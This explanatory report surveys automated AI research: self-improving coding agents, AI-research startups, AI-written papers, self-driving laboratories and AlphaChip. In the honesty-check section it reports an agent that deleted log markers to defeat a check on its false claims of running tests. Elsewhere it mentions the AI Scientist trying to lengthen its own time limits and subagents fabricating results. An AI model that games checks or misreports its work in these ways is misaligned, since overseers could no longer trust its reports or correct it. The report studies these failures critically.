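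The comparison is not entirely fair. Both versions ran for the same number of rounds, but the full run cost more than twice as much as the version with a fixed modifier, which cost about $10,000. Zhang and colleagues point out that the cheaper version had nearly stopped improving, so more money might not have helped it much. Luck is a less likely explanation for the difference, because three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

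The final scores are probably somewhat too high, because the search selected the best of many agents using the same problems on which they were scored. On the whole Polyglot benchmark, the winning agent scored 30.7%, down from 38% on the problems used for selection. The starting agent's score barely changed, at 14.2%, so the gain was about a third smaller.

The agents' discoveries were useful but fairly ordinary engineering. They learned to view selected lines of a file and to replace a particular piece of text without rewriting the rest of it. They also began to make several attempts at a problem and use a language model to pick the best one.

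### Replacing a proof with a test

The system is named after Schmidhuber's 2003 Gödel machine, which spends part of its time searching for mathematical proofs about its own code. The Gödel machine can rewrite its code only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility, the average score it can expect on the goal its designers gave it. It can change any part of the program, including the part that searches for proofs.

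Nobody has built a practical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Zhang and colleagues argue that such a proof is impossible for most changes to a modern AI system. For example, a new testing tool may seem obviously useful for a coding agent, but its effect depends on how the language model was trained and what it is working on. Zhang and colleagues therefore try each change and measure its effect.

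A test gives much weaker assurance than a valid proof, because it covers only the problems in it, while the proof covers every situation that its assumptions describe. Test scores are also partly random. If an agent solves 24 of 60 problems, its score of 40% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the search could easily rank a slightly worse agent above a better one.

Schmidhuber's machine also had to prove that making a change now was better than continuing to look for another. This requirement was meant to stop it from accepting a small improvement that led to no further ones. If the Darwin Gödel Machine makes such a change, it can return to earlier versions in its archive, but this doesn't guarantee that it will find better changes from there.

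The test also measures something narrower than the proof would. Recursive improvement depends on how good an agent's descendants will be, but the Darwin Gödel Machine measures only how well the agent solves programming problems today. Its designers assume that a better programmer will also be better at improving itself. One successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, is meant to reduce this problem by judging agents partly by their descendants, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

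Even a proof that a change helps the program achieve its written goal would not make self-modification safe in general, because the designers may have written down the wrong goal.

### The language model stayed the same

All of these gains came from changes to the code around the language model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version could rewrite the script that trains its own model, but they did not try this because training is expensive and would have complicated the experiment. The agents also could not change the archive, the rule for choosing parents or the benchmark.

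The Polyglot results show how much the model matters. The search raised the score of agents using o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, from 14.2% to 30.7%. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.5 Sonnet into the starting agent instead, it scored 32.0% without any search. The code from the search added only 1.3 points to that score. It helped far more on SWE-bench, where the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% with the starting code and 59.5% with the code from the search. The benefit of improving the code around a model therefore depends on both the model and the task.

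Later systems let agents change more of their own code. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Hyperagents, from 2026, also makes the procedure for modifying agents editable. Another successor, Live-SWE-Agent, changes its own tools while working on a problem. These systems come closer to Schmidhuber's idea of a program that could rewrite any part of itself, but they still change only the code around a model.

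Recursive's 2026 experiments do improve the training of language models, but those models are small and separate from the ones that run the research. Agents may also be able to alter models directly. In November, the newsletter writer thezvi reported in *AI #193* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can usefully edit a language model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. That would be an important ability, but making a useful edit is not the same as producing a better successor. None of these systems has trained a better version of the model it runs on and then used that version to continue the research. OpenAI and Anthropic come closer, since their models help to build the next ones, but people still direct that work.

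### How one agent defeated a check on its honesty

Zhang and colleagues also tried to use the method to make an agent more honest. When its input became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote that it had run tests and that they had all passed, when it had not run any. The researchers ran a new search that rewarded agents for preventing these false reports, with a maximum score of 2.

The check relied on markers that the agent's code wrote into a log whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool instead of using it. Zhang and colleagues hid the checking program from the agents during self-modification and told them not to change the markers.

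Over 150 rounds, one agent reached a score of 1.67 by legitimate means. Its ancestors had improved the log, then tried methods such as deleting reports of tools that had never run. Another agent got a perfect 2.0 after only two changes by removing the markers from the log, which disabled the check but left the false reports in place.

Zhang and colleagues published the case, including the code change, and called this form of reward hacking "objective hacking". They found that it happened more often when agents could see the checking program. Hiding the program did not prevent it, however, because the check still depended on code that the agents could edit. Such a check would be safer if it recorded tool use from outside the agent.

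Zhang and colleagues also ran the agents in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, with strict time limits. This can prevent damage to other computers, but it cannot stop an agent from cheating on a test inside the sandbox. The archive is more useful against cheating because it records every change, so people can trace a suspicious score back to its cause. But a search that favours high scores can pass a successful cheat on to many descendants before anyone checks. The researchers also suggest adding a part that agents cannot modify and that can stop the rest of the system.

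Recursive's founders put more faith in having AI systems check one another. NDTV's *When AI Builds AI* describes Rocktäschel's earlier work on "rainbow teaming", in which one AI system repeatedly looks for weaknesses in another. In an interview with Thought Economics, Socher went further, arguing that having several superintelligences would drive the net risk of catastrophe towards zero. That is a lot to expect, because although a second system may find faults that people would miss, systems built by similar methods may share blind spots, and they could also cooperate against people.

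## Autoscience, Mirendil and Core Automation: research by agents as a business

Discovery Loop and Recursive want to use automated research on their own systems before anyone else's. Autoscience and Mirendil intend to sell it from the start, mainly to organisations that want better AI models but have no large research staff. Core Automation, like the bigger companies, is automating its own laboratory first. The value of the service to customers would depend on how good the agents' research is, and much of the public evidence of that comes from papers written by AI systems.

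### Three business plans

Autoscience, based in San Mateo, California, announced in March 2026 that it had raised $14 million, about 1% of what Discovery Loop raised. Its agents work continuously to improve customers' machine learning models, and it is starting with finance, manufacturing and fraud detection. According to R&D World, it has two systems. Carl proposes new methods and writes papers about them, and Mira puts such ideas into the models that customers use. Eliot Cowan, the chief executive, says the company sets about 100 agents to work independently on the same problem and keeps the best result.

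This approach suits problems where solutions can be scored easily and reliably. A bank, for example, knows which of its old transactions were fraudulent, so it can test 100 fraud detectors on transactions that none of them has seen. Some of the winner's lead will be luck, so the bank needs another set of unseen transactions to measure how good the winner is.

Cowan argues that companies no longer lack ideas, but take months or even more than a year to put the latest research into their models. He said Autoscience itself sometimes produces "more papers than we can even read ourselves," and he expects that some research will soon build on papers that no human has read. The company also plans to use its system to improve the system's own training.

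Mirendil has raised far more money for a more ambitious product. Its founders, Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta, worked together at Google and then at Anthropic, which they left in December 2025. At Anthropic, Neyshabur co-led a team that was trying to build an AI scientist and Mehta started an effort to automate AI research, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026). They now want to sell a platform that designs experiments, searches for good settings, evaluates models and runs the next round of training. Neyshabur calls this "AI for AI for science". For example, a university biology laboratory could use the platform to build a model for finding drug targets without a machine learning team (Dina, *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI*, 2026).

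The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz gives the commercial reasoning in *Investing in Mirendil*: most large AI companies have built such a platform for themselves but have little reason to sell it to competitors. According to vc.ru's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, *Стартап Mirendil, разрабатывающий ИИ-инструменты, которые ускоряют создание других ИИ-моделей, привлёк $200 млн*, Anthropic also forbids customers to use its models to build competing products and calls this standard practice. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in Mirendil, so it has an interest in this argument, but Anthropic's terms of service support the argument.

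Investors put $200 million into Mirendil in June 2026, at a valuation of about $1 billion, and another $1 billion in November. The company did not disclose its valuation for the November round, but the Wall Street Journal reported that it was $5 billion. Google took part in that round, so Google or its parent company has now invested in Mirendil, Discovery Loop and Recursive.

Core Automation treats automation mainly as a way to find new kinds of AI. Its founder, Jerry Tworek, led work on the o1 and o3 reasoning models at OpenAI, which he left in January 2026. He wants to build "the most automated AI lab in the world", in which small teams with agents do work that used to take whole organisations, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. The company is looking for learning methods that go beyond today's training and for architectures that scale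 better than the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

One of its aims is continual learning. Today's models stop learning when their training ends, but Tworek wants systems that keep learning from what happens while people use them. Rzeczpospolita's *Polski naukowiec z OpenAI chce zbudować własne imperium. Miliard dolarów na start* (2026) reported in January that he was seeking between $500 million and $1 billion, and mentioned rumours on social media that he plans to develop methods that need a hundredth of the usual data. If continual learning works, it will make safety testing harder, because a model's behaviour may change after it has passed its tests.

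### A language model built by one researcher

Mirendil's main evidence so far is a language model for code called Mirendil-Base. Mirendil (2026) says that one researcher, with agents, trained it from scratch in three and a half months using less than $10 million in compute. 杨 (2026) reports in *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队* that the project began with an empty code repository and used only public data, and that agents did more than 99% of the coding, debugging and troubleshooting.

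Mirendil compared the model with five others on seven code repositories that it had not used in training, measuring how well each model predicted the code. Only Kimi K3, a leading open model from China, did better. This is a good result for such a small project, though Mirendil chose the test. A model that predicts code well may still be poor at finishing programming tasks, which takes further training.

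The researcher behind Mirendil-Base chose which ideas to pursue and which results to trust, so this was assisted research. It does not support the claim in Kleiner Perkins' *Mirendil building the system that builds systems* that AI models are now doing meaningful research and no longer merely assisting with it. Mirendil acknowledges that it is still some way from fully autonomous self-improvement. Kleiner Perkins co-led both of Mirendil's funding rounds.

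The project suggests that one person can direct work that normally takes a large team. 凤凰网's *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026) puts the usual team at several dozen people at least, and hundreds at the largest companies. The project does not show that a newcomer could do the same, because the researcher worked at a company whose founders had helped build Gemini and had already tried to automate AI research at Anthropic.

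Mirendil is turning this way of working into a product called Lor, in which hundreds of agents write code and run experiments for days at a time. In November Lor was open only to invited users.

### How the AI Scientist writes a paper

The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, is the best-documented system for writing research papers, and its code is public. Chris Lu, Cong Lu and colleagues described the first version in *The AI Scientist* (2024). One of those colleagues, Jeff Clune, later co-founded Recursive.

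The system starts from a template, a small working experiment that people wrote, such as a script that trains a tiny language model. A large language model reads the template and proposes ideas, each with a plan for testing it and a score for how interesting, new and feasible it is. It then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, and drops ideas that someone seems to have published already.

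For each remaining idea, a coding assistant edits the template and runs up to five rounds of experiments. If the code crashes, the assistant reads the error message and tries again, up to four times. The assistant then plots the results and takes notes on them. The language model uses the graphs and notes to write the paper section by section. It also looks for earlier work to cite and corrects errors in the formatting code.

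Finally, an automated reviewer scores the paper, using the form that the machine learning conference NeurIPS gives its human reviewers. Lu and colleagues tested this reviewer on 500 papers submitted to another conference. Its decision matched the conference's about 70% of the time, close to the 73% they give for human reviewers.

Each paper cost less than $15. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the system turned 38 of 51 ideas about diffusion models (which generate images) into finished papers, but only 20 of 52 ideas about language models. When some experiments ran too long, it tried to change the code to give itself more time instead of making them faster.

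An independent trial, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025), was less favourable. It found that 42% of the experiments failed because of coding errors. The novelty check also labelled well-known techniques as new, because it relied on simple keyword searches. This weakness is serious because the system is cheap and can produce unoriginal papers faster than anyone can read them.

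Sakana's second version, the AI Scientist-v2 (2025), no longer needs a template. It writes several versions of an experiment, repairs or abandons those that crash, and builds on the most promising. Another model checks whether the graphs are readable. A run costs roughly $20 to $25. Sakana warns users that this version succeeds less often than the first and does not necessarily write better papers when a good template is available. Sakana's paper *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, published in *Nature* in 2026, describes both versions.

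### What a workshop paper and a Kaggle medal measure

Autoscience calls Carl the first AI system to produce a peer-reviewed paper, although reviewers accepted papers from both Carl and Sakana's system for workshops at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The company told SiliconANGLE that Carl's paper needed only small human edits to citations and formatting (*Autoscience builds automated research lab for machine learning models with $14M*, 2026).

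Researchers often present early or unfinished work at workshops, which are smaller meetings attached to a conference. Sakana's researchers put typical acceptance rates at 60–70% for workshops and 20–30% for the main conferences. They submitted three papers, picked from a larger number, and one scored high enough for acceptance. They withdrew it, as agreed with the organisers beforehand. Even if each paper had only a 30% chance of acceptance, at least one of the three would get in about two-thirds of the time.

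The successful paper reported that a method had not worked, and the workshop was about disappointing results in deep learning. That is a legitimate subject, but it suits an automated system unusually well because most ideas fail. Sakana's own researchers judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference.

Intology, another AI company, says its system Zochi has passed a harder test. According to the company, the language-research conference ACL accepted a paper by Zochi into its main proceedings in 2025, though people helped to prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. Even a main conference's review can be unreliable. NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that about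 half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. They add that a company can submit many papers that cost little to produce and announce only those that get in.

Autoscience's silver medal comes from Kaggle, a website that runs data science competitions. In contests with at least 1,000 teams, Kaggle gives silver medals to the teams in the top 5% that did not win gold. With 3,300 teams, that is roughly 17th to 165th place. This is more selective than a workshop, and a lenient reviewer cannot raise the score.

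But the competition tested only a small part of research. Entrants in Santa 2025 had to pack between 1 and 200 Christmas-tree shapes into the smallest possible square, although Autoscience describes it as a machine learning competition. Kaggle supplied the question and the scoring rule, and entrants could check each attempt exactly. AlphaEvolve had already shown that agents can do well on problems like this. Kaggle users also often share their code during a competition, so a team that places highly may not have found its method alone. The medal is good evidence that Autoscience's system can optimise a given score, which is much of what its customers are paying for, but not that it can choose a worthwhile question.

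### Agents against the original researchers

Kirgis and colleagues, a group including researchers from Princeton and the UK AI Security Institute, tested open-ended research more directly. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers.

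One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works on tables has changed from the data it was trained on. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, more money for graphics processors and full access to the web. It could also have other AI systems review its drafts.

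The agents did all of the engineering. They read the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 collaborators who answered, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The original researchers found the agents' first ideas sensible and similar to their own.

Even so, they rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand, and then drawn conclusions that were too broad. In the project on changing data, the agent tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that no approach of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this "a huge leap". Both papers were also very hard to read.

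The agents had plenty of chances to do better. The one studying personas had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it noticed many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed better data or a new approach. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

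Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in the agents' logs, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. Subagents made up or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case.

To check whether the model or the software around it had caused the mistakes, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on changing data with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent found a real set of changing data but otherwise made most of the same mistakes. It also used its whole budget in just over two days, mostly to try out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly.

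Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents would fail. Before the experiment, the median guess among twelve collaborators was a 30% chance of an acceptable paper. At that rate, both papers would be rejected about half the time. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Stronger models have come out since the experiment.

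The logs are more informative than the scores because they show the same errors of judgement across different projects and models. They also fit Anthropic's finding that its models rarely improved on a researcher's next step when that step was good. More agents might help, as they do at Autoscience, but only if there is a way to identify the best paper among a hundred. The agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft, but both papers were bad, so we can't tell whether it would have recognised a good one. An outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents relied too heavily on its recommendations.

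The study does not rule out that agents can speed up AI research. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that much of AI development may consist of improving measurable scores, which agents do well. A company with good researchers could let agents do the engineering and leave the judgement to its staff, as Mirendil did.

### Spreading research automation beyond the large laboratories

Selling these tools widely would let more people take part in AI research. Mirendil expects that teams in robotics, chip design and medicine could train models on their own data instead of adapting someone else's. Outsiders could also check the large companies' claims more easily. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had limited its ability to do frontier AI research. Such a limit may prevent misuse, but it leaves the public with weaker evidence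 about what the best models can do.

Access would still be unequal. Mirendil expects compute, data and good judgement to become the main limits once agents take over the engineering, and 凤凰网 concludes that the barrier to training a large model has hardly fallen. Most university laboratories could not afford a budget of $10 million, though many companies could. 凤凰网 also reports that Mirendil-Base is meant for researchers and engineers inside frontier AI laboratories. If so, the first people to benefit may be those who already have the most compute.

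The danger is that more developers could make AI more capable without being able to test it properly. Mirendil had only about 20 technical staff in June. A company of that size can now train a large model, but it cannot have a safety team like those at the biggest developers, and laws that apply only above a certain level of compute or revenue may not cover it. When agents replace most of a development team, fewer people remain who might notice a problem or refuse to continue. The agents could do some of the safety work, but the Kirgis study suggests that they are weakest at deciding what makes a good test and whether its result means anything.

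The risk of accelerating AI progress depends on the product. An agent that improves a bank's fraud detector adds little to general AI capabilities. A platform that can train new coding models is a greater concern, because those models can power the next research agents.

A company that keeps such a platform on its own computers can choose its customers, watch for dangerous projects and cut off access. It loses most of that control if it lets customers download the models. Careful companies have a limited effect on their own, because a customer whom Anthropic refuses to help with AI research can buy that help from another company.

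## Automating laboratory science and chip design

Mirendil's agents can test a machine learning idea by running a program, but a company that wants a better battery material has to mix the ingredients, bake them and measure the result. Periodic Labs and Lila Sciences are building robotic laboratories for this kind of work. Edison Scientific, an offshoot of the non-profit FutureHouse, automates the reading and data analysis for biology experiments. Ricursive Intelligence works on chip design, which is mostly digital until a factory makes the chip.

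AlphaEvolve could generate thousands of candidates and keep the best because testing them took little time and money. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that biomedical research lacks this advantage, since each test is slow and expensive and answers only part of the question.

### How a self-driving laboratory works

A self-driving laboratory runs a research loop in which robots do the physical work. R&D World's *Atinary launches its first self-driving lab in Boston* lists the steps as design, make, test, analyse and learn.

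The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which makes inorganic powders, is the best-known example. The review *Artificial intelligence-driven autonomous laboratory for accelerating chemical discovery* outlines its workflow. The system first picks a target compound that should be stable according to physical calculations. A model trained on published recipes suggests ingredients and an oven temperature. Robots mix the powders, bake them and put the product in an X-ray machine. A second model uses the X-ray pattern to identify which compounds have formed. If the product contains too little of the target, another algorithm uses the result to choose a different recipe.

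Many self-driving laboratories choose the next sample with a statistical model. For every untried recipe, the model estimates the likely result, μ, and the uncertainty of that estimate, σ. A common rule is to pick the recipe with the highest value of

μ + κσ

where κ is a number that people set. A high κ favours recipes the laboratory knows little about, while κ = 0 always favours the one that already looks best.

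Suppose the aim is a powder that conducts ions well, and κ is 1. The model predicts a score of 6 for baking at 700 °C, with an uncertainty of only 0.5 because the laboratory has tried similar temperatures. It predicts 5 for 800 °C, with an uncertainty of 2, and 3 for 900 °C, with an uncertainty of 1. The totals are 6.5, 7 and 4, so the robots bake the next sample at 800 °C. If that sample scores only 4, the model lowers both its estimate and its uncertainty for 800 °C, and the robots bake the next one at 700 °C.

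The baking takes hours whether a person or a robot loads the oven. If one round takes a day from powder to measurement, a laboratory that waits for each result completes seven rounds a week. Recursive's Nanochat experiments took five minutes each, so a single chip could run about 2,000 in the same time. A laboratory can partly compensate by handling many samples at once. Radical AI in New York makes and measures more than 25 alloys a day (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab*). That is about 175 a week, but if it runs them in daily batches, it can still use results to plan the next batch only seven times a week.

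*Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the A-Lab now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. Much of that gain must come from working all night on many samples. When a rack jams or an ingredient runs out, the experiments stop and a graduate student gets an alert, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem remotely.

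Leash Biosciences, a small American company, avoids the wait by letting agents practise on experiments its laboratory has already done. It has tested 6.3 million molecules against nearly 1,000 proteins. An agent picks an experiment and gets the recorded result at once. In six weeks, agents worked through about 100,000 series of experiments this way. They often chose unpromising experiments and did not always change their plans when results contradicted their predictions, according to *ИИ-учёных будут обучать на 44 млрд результатов реальных экспериментов* (2026). Kirgis and colleagues saw similar weaknesses in agents doing machine learning research, but a bad choice wastes more time when each real experiment takes a day. Recorded results also cannot show what would happen in an experiment nobody has done.

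### Periodic Labs and Lila Sciences

Periodic Labs wants to build AI scientists that learn from their own laboratories as well as from published papers. Its founders are Liam Fedus, a former head of research at OpenAI who helped create ChatGPT, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led materials and chemistry research at Google Brain and DeepMind. Periodic's law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2025), announced the company's $300 million seed round, whose investors included Nvidia and Jeff Dean, then still at Google. In May 2026 gentic.news reported that Periodic was raising at least $500 million more at a valuation of $7.5 billion, almost six times its earlier valuation, but did not report that the deal had closed.

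The company uses the results of physical experiments as the reward for training its AI, instead of a score from a program. It also expects to learn from failed experiments, which scientists rarely publish, so models trained only on published successes have little information about what goes wrong. Financial Express' *IITian rejects Meta's million-dollar job offer to launch an Nvidia-backed startup* describes this plan and hopes for better superconductors and semiconductors, but names no material the system has discovered.

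Results from another start-up, Discovered Materials, show why materials companies want their own laboratories. The company, which looks for chip materials, had AI models propose candidates and screened them by computer. More than 500 passed, but an automated check of the recipes for making them rated only one plausible enough to try in a laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *Discovered Materials Announced $9 Million Seed Round for Chip Research in August* (2026). The company also gave leading models several days on each of five open problems in materials science, and they made little progress. One of its founders says in Fernholz's *A YC startup is putting $1M behind 5 unsolved materials science problems* that such problems are harder to state precisely than mathematical ones.

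Lila Sciences, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, calls its goal "scientific superintelligence" and works on both biology and materials. On 1 December 2026 Amazon said it would spend up to $100 million on research in Lila's laboratories, starting with data-centre cooling, lower-carbon fuels, heat-sealable packaging, and tiny material flaws that cause errors in quantum computers. According to Reuters' *Amazon taps AI startup Lila Sciences to find new materials*, Lila had done little work in these areas, but a trial impressed Amazon's staff. Neither company gave figures from the trial, so the contract is better evidence that Amazon has confidence in Lila than that Lila has made a discovery.

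Lila raised $115 million in October 2025 at a valuation of more than $1.3 billion, and in late 2026 it was in talks to raise money at a much higher valuation. Its chief executive, Geoffrey von Maltzahn, says the bottleneck in using AI for science is "verification in reality". AI chooses the individual experiments, but Amazon's scientists choose the problems, so the arrangement is assisted research.

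### The dispute over the A-Lab

The A-Lab's first major paper showed that robots can make samples faster than an automated system can reliably identify them. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the laboratory had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. The targets came partly from stability calculations at Google DeepMind, where Cubuk worked on predicting new crystals before he founded Periodic.

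*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined the A-Lab's published X-ray data and concluded that the lab had not discovered any new materials. One of its two main objections was that the software that matched X-ray patterns to compounds was unreliable and had accepted poor matches.

The second objection was that the calculations assumed each element would occupy its own set of positions in a crystal's regular pattern. In real materials, similar elements often share the same positions at random. A disordered crystal of this kind can have the same ingredients as the predicted one and a very similar X-ray pattern. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered materials that were already known.

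Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied that a person could have analysed the X-ray data better, but that the paper was meant to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a reasonable defence of the robots, which did make the samples, but a weaker one of the autonomous loop, because the A-Lab relied on the automated analysis to decide whether a recipe had worked and whether to try another. *Nature* later corrected the paper.

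Some later laboratories use stronger checks. A robotic chemistry laboratory at the University of Liverpool, described in *Nature* in 2024, measures both the mass of its product molecules and their response to a magnetic field, because a wrong product that passes one test may fail the other. A referee quoted in the paper's *Peer Review File* saw the use of several techniques as one of the paper's advances. The Liverpool group had worked on mobile robots since at least 2020, so its checks were not necessarily a response to the A-Lab.

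The A-Lab now measures how well some of its battery materials conduct ions. This partly avoids the argument about novelty, since a material that conducts better is useful even if somebody has made it before. People still direct the research and decide what to test next.

### Kosmos, an AI scientist for biology

FutureHouse, a San Francisco non-profit, set out to build an AI scientist for biology. In 2025 its system Robin proposed ripasudil, an existing eye drug, as a treatment for a common cause of blindness, though people carried out the experiments and tested the drug only on cells. That year FutureHouse spun out Edison Scientific to sell such systems. The new company has $70 million from investors and says it builds agents that "make medicines for humanity". The drug company Incyte agreed to use Edison Scientific's main system, Kosmos, in May 2026, and Pfizer followed in the autumn. The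 announcements of these deals report no measured benefit, but Incyte and Edison Scientific plan to track how Kosmos affects decisions and the productivity of drug development.

A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a goal, and the system works for up to 12 hours (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, *Kosmos*, 2025). In each cycle it assigns up to ten tasks to agents that either analyse data by writing and running code or read scientific papers. Summaries of their findings go into a shared record, called a "world model". Kosmos uses this record to choose the next tasks, so later agents can build on what earlier ones found. In an average run, the agents read 1,500 papers and run 42,000 lines of code. At the end, Kosmos writes three or four reports in which every statement cites a paper or an analysis.

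In one test, Kosmos received chemical measurements from the brains of mice whose body temperature had dropped, which protects the brain from injury. It concluded that the cold brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA, which the researchers who collected the data had also found but not yet published. Kosmos also tried to rule out that the brains were making these molecules from scratch, but that would require another experiment, because the data showed how much of each chemical was present and not how fast the brain was making it.

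To check Kosmos's accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports. Scientists who could not see the code or papers behind a statement tried to confirm it with their own analysis or a search of the literature. The paper gives the results as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Basis of the statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
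| Published papers | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All statements | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Kosmos was least accurate when stating what results mean, and these statements matter most. Mitchener and colleagues think it tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically important ones, and note that it overstates its claims. Only 19 interpretations were sampled, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Each discovery in a report rests on about 25 claims, so at the overall error rate about five of those claims would be wrong. A scientist can trace every claim to its source, but finding the wrong ones takes time.

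Edison bases its claim that Kosmos can do six months of research in a day on estimates from seven academic groups that collaborated with it. The groups looked at the findings from 20-cycle runs and estimated that the work would have taken them 6.1 months on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 months. Mitchener and colleagues also made their own estimate, allowing 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each data analysis. For an average run, that comes to 375 hours of reading and 332 hours of analysis, or about four months of work.

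Neither method compares Kosmos with people doing the same project. The second method assumes that a scientist would read all 1,500 papers, but a good scientist would probably skip most of them. The groups' estimates are more relevant because they concern the findings, but guesses made after seeing the answer are unreliable. The estimates also suggest diminishing returns, since the estimated time only doubled when the number of cycles rose from 5 to 20.

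The six months that Kosmos could save do not include collecting the data or checking the reports. For one of its discoveries, Kosmos analysed data from the brain cells of mice up to 28 months old and proposed why a region that Alzheimer's disease affects early becomes vulnerable. A laboratory starting that experiment from nothing would have to wait more than two years for the mice to age before Kosmos could analyse the full data.

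Other systems connect the analysis to new experiments. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, software searched about 60,000 known facts about yeast for patterns and combined these with laboratory measurements to produce 1,933 hypotheses. A language model helped design experiments, and robots did much of the physical work. One result was that a chemical called aminoadipate partly protects yeast from formic acid. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* reports that people chose which hypotheses to test and did some physical tasks.

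### AlphaChip and Ricursive Intelligence

Physical tests are also slow in chip design, because a factory must make the chip first, but designers can predict much of a chip's behaviour by computer. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led Google's AlphaChip project, founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025 to automate more of the design process. TechCrunch reported in February 2026 that the company had raised $335 million within four months, at a valuation of $4 billion. Its investors are relying largely on AlphaChip, whose results are still disputed.

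AlphaChip does floorplanning, which means deciding where the parts of a chip go. A section of a chip may contain hundreds of large components, mostly blocks of memory, and millions of tiny ones. If connected parts are far apart, signals take longer and use more power. If too many wires have to pass through the same area, they may not fit.

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) described the system in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*. A neural network reads the list of components and connections, then places the large components one at a time on a grid. A conventional program fills in the small ones. The system then calculates a reward:

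reward = −(wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density)

The weights λ and γ determine how much crowded wiring and crowded components count against a layout. As in neural architecture search, the system adjusts the network so that choices leading to high rewards become more likely. The reward is a quick estimate, because a full check with commercial design software can take days. AlphaChip first trains on earlier chip sections, which should help it with new ones. The paper reported that AlphaChip produced layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human designers, who needed months.

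In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tried to reproduce the method from Google's 2021 paper. They used Google's public code and rebuilt some parts that Google had not released. On their test circuits, the method was usually outperformed by a commercial tool from Cadence and by simulated annealing, an older technique that makes random changes and accepts fewer bad ones over time. They also found that Google's code used starting positions from another company's commercial software, which the 2021 paper had not made clear.

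Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the test was unfair because Cheng and colleagues had skipped the practice on earlier chips, used much less computing power, stopped training too soon and tested circuits that used older manufacturing technology than Google's chips. *Nature* investigated the 2021 paper and let it stand. Igor Markov, another critic, remained unconvinced, pointing out that Google's main comparisons used chip designs that outsiders could not examine. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and the three defenders had built AlphaChip.

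The lack of practice on earlier chips is a serious flaw in the critics' test, because learning from them is AlphaChip's main selling point. But the results show that without this practice, its learning method offers no clear advantage. Google says it has used AlphaChip in several generations of its AI chips, the TPUs. For the sixth generation, it reported that AlphaChip laid out 25 sections with wires 6.2% shorter than in human experts' layouts. This is good evidence that the system is useful to Google, but not that it beats the best commercial tools. A convincing comparison would give each method the same modern circuits and computing budget, and let AlphaChip practise first.

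Better chips could speed up AI research because they allow more experiments for the same money and electricity. Google trains its models on TPUs, including those that AlphaChip helped to lay out. Ricursive wants to speed up this cycle, in which AI helps design the chips used to develop better AI. However, shorter wires do not make training faster by the same percentage, and chips designed automatically still take time to manufacture. If a chip takes 18 months to design and six to manufacture and test, cutting the design time to one month would shorten the total from 24 months to seven. Even faster design could then save at most one more month.

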